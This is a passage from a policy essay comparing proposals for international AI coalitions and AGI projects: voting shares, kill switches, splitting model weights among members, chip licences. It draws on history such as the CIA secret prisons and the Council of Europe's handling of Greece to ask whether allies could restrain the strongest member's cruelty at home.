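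Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences, drones and intelligence, and agree on safety tests for new models. Amodei wants these benefits to attract countries that would not join out of principle alone, until, ideally, every country belonged. If some governments stayed committed to repression, the members would be well placed to contain them.

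One condition addresses internal cruelty directly by requiring members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. A court or legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, which would in effect replace soldiers' refusal to fire as a check on the government. The police could not use such weapons at all. Government agencies could no longer get round privacy law by buying personal data from companies. Anyone facing a lawsuit or penalty from the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

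But Amodei also writes that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. He does not explain who would decide that a member had broken the condition, or what would happen next. Expulsion is the obvious penalty, but defence alliances are reluctant to expel useful members. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967 and began torturing their opponents. The Council of Europe, which exists largely to protect human rights, was about to suspend Greece when Greece withdrew in December 1969. NATO valued Greece's bases and kept it as a member throughout the dictatorship, which collapsed in 1974. Amodei's coalition would have to protect human rights as well as provide defence, and its strongest member would be the hardest to do without.

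Like Amodei's earlier plans, this one would benefit his company. But he also asks for binding rules on companies like his, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

### A project that might become a world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a more drastic possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it will follow, and the simplest choice is the project's own board. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, that board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build a robot army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It would then govern the world in practice, even if the project's founders had set it up only to do research. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is likely enough to affect who should run the project, though they don't predict it,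 because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated AI progress will be.

They would prefer governments to a private company, since a company's rules were never designed for political power and its AI might obey its chief executive. They also want several governments to share control, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a whole group is unlikely to.

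Suppose nine democracies each have an independent 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that all nine do is one in a billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 61%, and the chance that the strongest one does is still 10%. His argument therefore depends on whether eight healthy democracies could restrain the strongest member, and AI that manipulated voters in one country might well be manipulating voters in the others too.

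MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the project to democracies, partly because the United States would never share so much power with everyone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% still approved.

Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, because after AGI a government could multiply its population with digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, the country that copied people fastest would take over. The shares would also be unequal, because under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could eventually become badly out of proportion. Digital minds would have no votes of their own, so if they were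 the victims, a member country would have to speak for them.

Finally, the arrangement would be temporary. A draft treaty would end it in 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first, on the theory that people will design a better government with more time and AI to help them. The model is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the American government backed Intelsat because it wanted a victory in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise have a monopoly. The United States held 61% of Intelsat under the interim agreements of 1964, but the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, let no member cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States therefore gave up its majority on schedule, though control of a satellite network could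 not have let it rule the world.

### What the other members could do

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members.

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
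| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no votes | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four of America's founding partners could block them.

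The two-thirds vote is a weaker check. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have at least 52 votes out of 77, or about 68%, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. The draft treaty also makes enforcement of its rules a major decision, so even with 52% the United States could veto any penalty against itself.

Its partners would have more influence over what the AI was willing to do. Four of them could refuse to approve a model until its developers had trained it to reject orders to torture or massacre people. MacAskill's draft similarly suggests that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. A president who wanted a crueller AI would then have to retrain the model, which would require access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

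Two physical safeguards would hinder him. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six founders' consent.

Cryptographers already know how to split a key like this. In the simplest version, the secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and two people each get a different point elsewhere on the line. One person alone learns nothing about the number, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Together, the two can draw the line and find the number. To require six people, the designer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

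The weak point is that a model normally has to be unlocked to run. American soldiers could enter a data centre on American soil while the model was running and force the engineers to copy it. They could also cut the cables to block the signal from a foreign kill switch.

A licence that expires would be harder to defeat, because the chips would stop working unless it was renewed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which rival blocs could each disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. It assumes that blocs would rarely withhold licences, and that weaker states would use the threat to negotiate a slower pace of development or a share of the technology. It also concedes that the guarantee might fail if the blocs' economies and technology diverged widely. A leading bloc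 that could design and build its own chips would leave out the licence requirement.

Any other country that left the project would lose its votes, its share of the profits and its right to buy the best chips. It would also have no leading AI model of its own, because it had agreed not to train one outside the project.

The smaller democracies would have much more leverage before they joined. MacAskill says they could threaten, for example, to withhold lithography machines, sell them to China, ban their citizens from working on American AI, or build a rival project as Europe did with Airbus. He wants them to form a group first and bargain together. But they would be bargaining mostly over their own access and safety, and Forethought says the plan is more feasible if the United States makes the day-to-day decisions.

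Amodei's looser coalition has no shared weights or foreign kill switches, so the best models would presumably stay with American companies. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that the United States may come to control the most powerful AI almost alone, when every country's security depends on access to it. An ally that relied on American AI for its security would hesitate to complain about conditions in an American prison.

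### The CIA's secret prisons

American allies have faced roughly this choice before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and tortured many of them. It ran prisons in Poland from December 2002, in Romania from September 2003 and in Lithuania from February 2005. Although most of the victims were foreigners and were held abroad, their treatment counts as internal cruelty because they were under American control.

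The host governments wanted American protection. Poland had joined NATO in 1999, and Romania and Lithuania joined in 2004. A US Senate committee reported in 2014 that one host, identifiable from the details as Poland, balked at taking more prisoners and became more flexible after the CIA gave it millions of dollars.

Other governments helped the CIA seize people. On 17 February 2003, American and Italian agents kidnapped an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar in Milan. The CIA flew him to Egypt, where he spent four years in prison and suffered torture. At the end of that year, Macedonian police detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, after mistaking him for someone else. They handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for four months before releasing him.

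The *Washington Post* revealed the eastern European prisons on 2 November 2005. Romania demanded that the prison on its soil close, and it did within days. The Lithuanian prison closed in March 2006, when local officials refused to let a sick prisoner into a hospital. Investigators from the Council of Europe and the European Parliament used flight records to trace much of the network. In February 2007 the Parliament condemned the governments that had cooperated, and counted at least 1,245 CIA flights through European airspace.

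The courts took much longer. In November 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping Abu Omar. None of them served a prison sentence in Italy, and Italian presidents later pardoned some of them. German prosecutors had obtained arrest warrants for 13 CIA agents over El-Masri's abduction, but the German government declined to ask for their extradition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia in 2012, Poland in 2014, Italy in 2016, and Romania and Lithuania in 2018. It ordered Poland to pay two prisoners at least €100,000 each. The court has no authority over the United States, so it could rule only against the states that had helped the CIA.

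Even so, the allies helped to end the programme. The Senate committee concluded that it had effectively ended by 2006 because of press reports, legal worries and declining cooperation from other countries. President Bush admitted in September 2006 that the prisons had existed, and President Obama banned them in January 2009.

The CIA needed the allies because it had chosen to hold these prisoners on their soil. The United States needed no ally's permission to run its prison at Guantánamo Bay, which opened in January 2002 and outlasted every secret prison in Europe despite years of European appeals to close it. A government that could use machines to guard its prisoners at home would have even less need for a host country, and it would leave no flight records for foreign investigators to find.

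Journalists, judges and members of parliament did the most to expose the secret prisons, often against the wishes of their own governments. A coalition would therefore protect people better if journalists, courts and parliaments could see how other member states used the shared AI. Ministers and intelligence services hid the prisons, so an agreement that gave this information only to them would leave it with the officials most likely to conceal abuse.

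### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Members may also have to worry about being thrown out. In his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of world output. If growth keeps accelerating, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after five more rounds only two people would remain in the group. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

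Davidson gives four reasons why the danger may not deter them:

- The 51 may simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do, although each coup makes the next one easier to imagine.
- A shared ideology such as democracy may hold them together, and no smaller group may find an equally strong reason to break away.
- AI may let countries make promises that they cannot break.
- The leader may be a single country, whose government can stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

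He finds the second and fourth most convincing, but the fourth does not apply to a coalition of independent states. Ideology could also divide the members. If members must reject repression to belong, a strong member could accuse a weak one of repression in order to exclude it.

Foresight might not even help the people whom the group would exclude first. Suppose everyone is equally strong and refuses to join any scheme that would later exclude them. In a group of three, two can safely exclude the third, since neither can then outgrow the other. In a group of four, three would have to combine to exclude the fourth, but one of those three would be next, so nobody joins and all four stay. Four is therefore a safe size, so in a group of five, four can exclude the fifth. By the same reasoning, the safe sizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. In Davidson's group of 100, 64 people would exclude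 the other 36 and stop there.

Real countries differ in economic size, which makes matters worse for America's allies. In Davidson's rounded figures, the United States has 25% of world output, and the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have 25.5%. Suppose the bloc outgrew everyone else and its members kept these proportions. The United States could then outgrow the rest of the bloc with a single partner, even Australia, because the two would have 26.5 units of output to the others' 24. The allies could outgrow the United States only if they all stayed together. Each would therefore have a strong reason to be the partner America kept, and an ally hoping for that would be unlikely to criticize American prisons.

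### Dividing power by constitution

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has long argued that countries can escape both war and tyranny by forming a union in which no part can rule the others. He calls this a negarchy, because each part can negate what another does. His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up most of their power to fight one another but kept their own militias. James Madison calculated in 1788 that the largest army the federal government could support was 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million militiamen.

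A coalition built on this principle would spread chips, model weights and weapons so widely that the strongest member would lose a fight against the others. No member would have 52% of the votes or half of the data centres. MacAskill already worries about what the United States would accept, and this coalition would require it to give up far more than he asks, because it now has most of the world's AI computing power.

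Deudney's example also shows how little a division of power can do for people inside a member state. The constitution of 1787 protected slave states from the federal government and obliged free states to return people who had escaped slavery. By 1860, nearly four million people in the country were enslaved. The states had restrained the central government effectively, and slaveholders were among those who benefited most. A coalition whose members kept full authority over their own affairs could protect a cruel member in the same way, unless its rules also gave rights to individuals and let a common court enforce them.

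Critics of Deudney doubt that authoritarian nuclear powers would join the union he proposes, since those powers would probably see it as a form of American domination. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Some of these critics conclude that only a true world government, with overwhelming force of its own, could end the danger of nuclear war.

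A researcher writing for Democracy Without Borders estimates that a world state that began as a democracy would be about as likely to remain one as national democracies have been since 1900. This counts against the claim that such a state would inevitably become a tyranny. But national democracies have had democratic neighbours to imitate, trade with and ask for help, and some recovered only after foreign armies freed them. A world state would have no such outside support.

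### Rivals who expect to lose

Any coalition strong enough to contain its rivals will also frighten them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the lead became permanent. He also complains that people who talk about leading in AI seldom specify which abilities they mean, how large the lead must be, or how long it must last. For example, a country might have the best model while its rival has more AI in its factories.

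Amodei had written that September that his measures could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted a Chinese technology commentator who called Amodei's argument hostile and groundless. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is probably better evidence. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as saying that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he feared that a few companies would keep it for themselves. Liu is only one engineer, but his post spread widely in China.

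Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues against an earlier version of Amodei's plan, saying that repression at home does not make a country dangerous abroad. It would judge countries by their aggression instead, says the United States has the worse record, and calls for cooperation with China through international institutions. This is a reasonable argument against treating every autocracy as a military threat, but governments that acted only on threats to themselves would leave repressed people to their rulers.

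Some plans for a dominant coalition would do that too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China and other adversaries a deal once they know they have lost. The adversaries would give up building superintelligence, and the winners would promise not to interfere in their affairs. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a government outside the project is in good standing if it doesn't train leading models without permission or attack members. It could persecute a minority and still receive cheap AI, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. The draft promises that nobody will use the project's AI to persecute people on their own soil, but good standing does not depend on this.

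Amodei's plan is better in this respect, because a government would have to give up AI-powered repression to get the chips. But the coalition would still be tempted to make exceptions. If a cruel government offered to stop work on a dangerous model, members would probably accept, as Varn's suppliers accepted the return of the fishing grounds.

### The bloc and the lone hegemon

A coalition could restrain its small members far more easily than its strongest one, so the four tests have different answers for each.

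| Test | Lone hegemon | Small member of a bloc | Strongest member of a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do others have the means to act? | No | Yes, they supply its chips, AI and defence | Only while they hold parts, keys or licences it can't replace |
| Are they willing? | Rarely, since resistance would be hopeless | Often, unless they need its bases or factories | Doubtful, because it protects them |
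| Would the ruler lose something he needs? | No | Yes | At first, but less each year |
| Does the pressure concern treatment at home? | Only as an appeal to conscience | Yes, if membership depends on it | In principle, though it may be able to veto a penalty |

Checks between members would most benefit people in the small ones. If a Dutch government turned its drones on protesters, other members could cut off its AI within days, and it would know this beforehand. People in the strongest member would depend almost entirely on safeguards that the other members had obtained while it still needed their cooperation.

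People outside a dominant coalition could be worse off than under a lone hegemon. A single country would need Dutch and Japanese suppliers for some years, and those suppliers could ask for something in return. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a consortium could contain the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single country to become too powerful for outsiders to challenge.

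Unlike a lone hegemon, a coalition has internal borders. Someone fleeing its strongest member could cross into another country with its own courts, newspapers and police, but would be safe there only if that country was willing to refuse its most important ally. Macedonia did not refuse the CIA when it wanted Khaled El-Masri, and handed him over.
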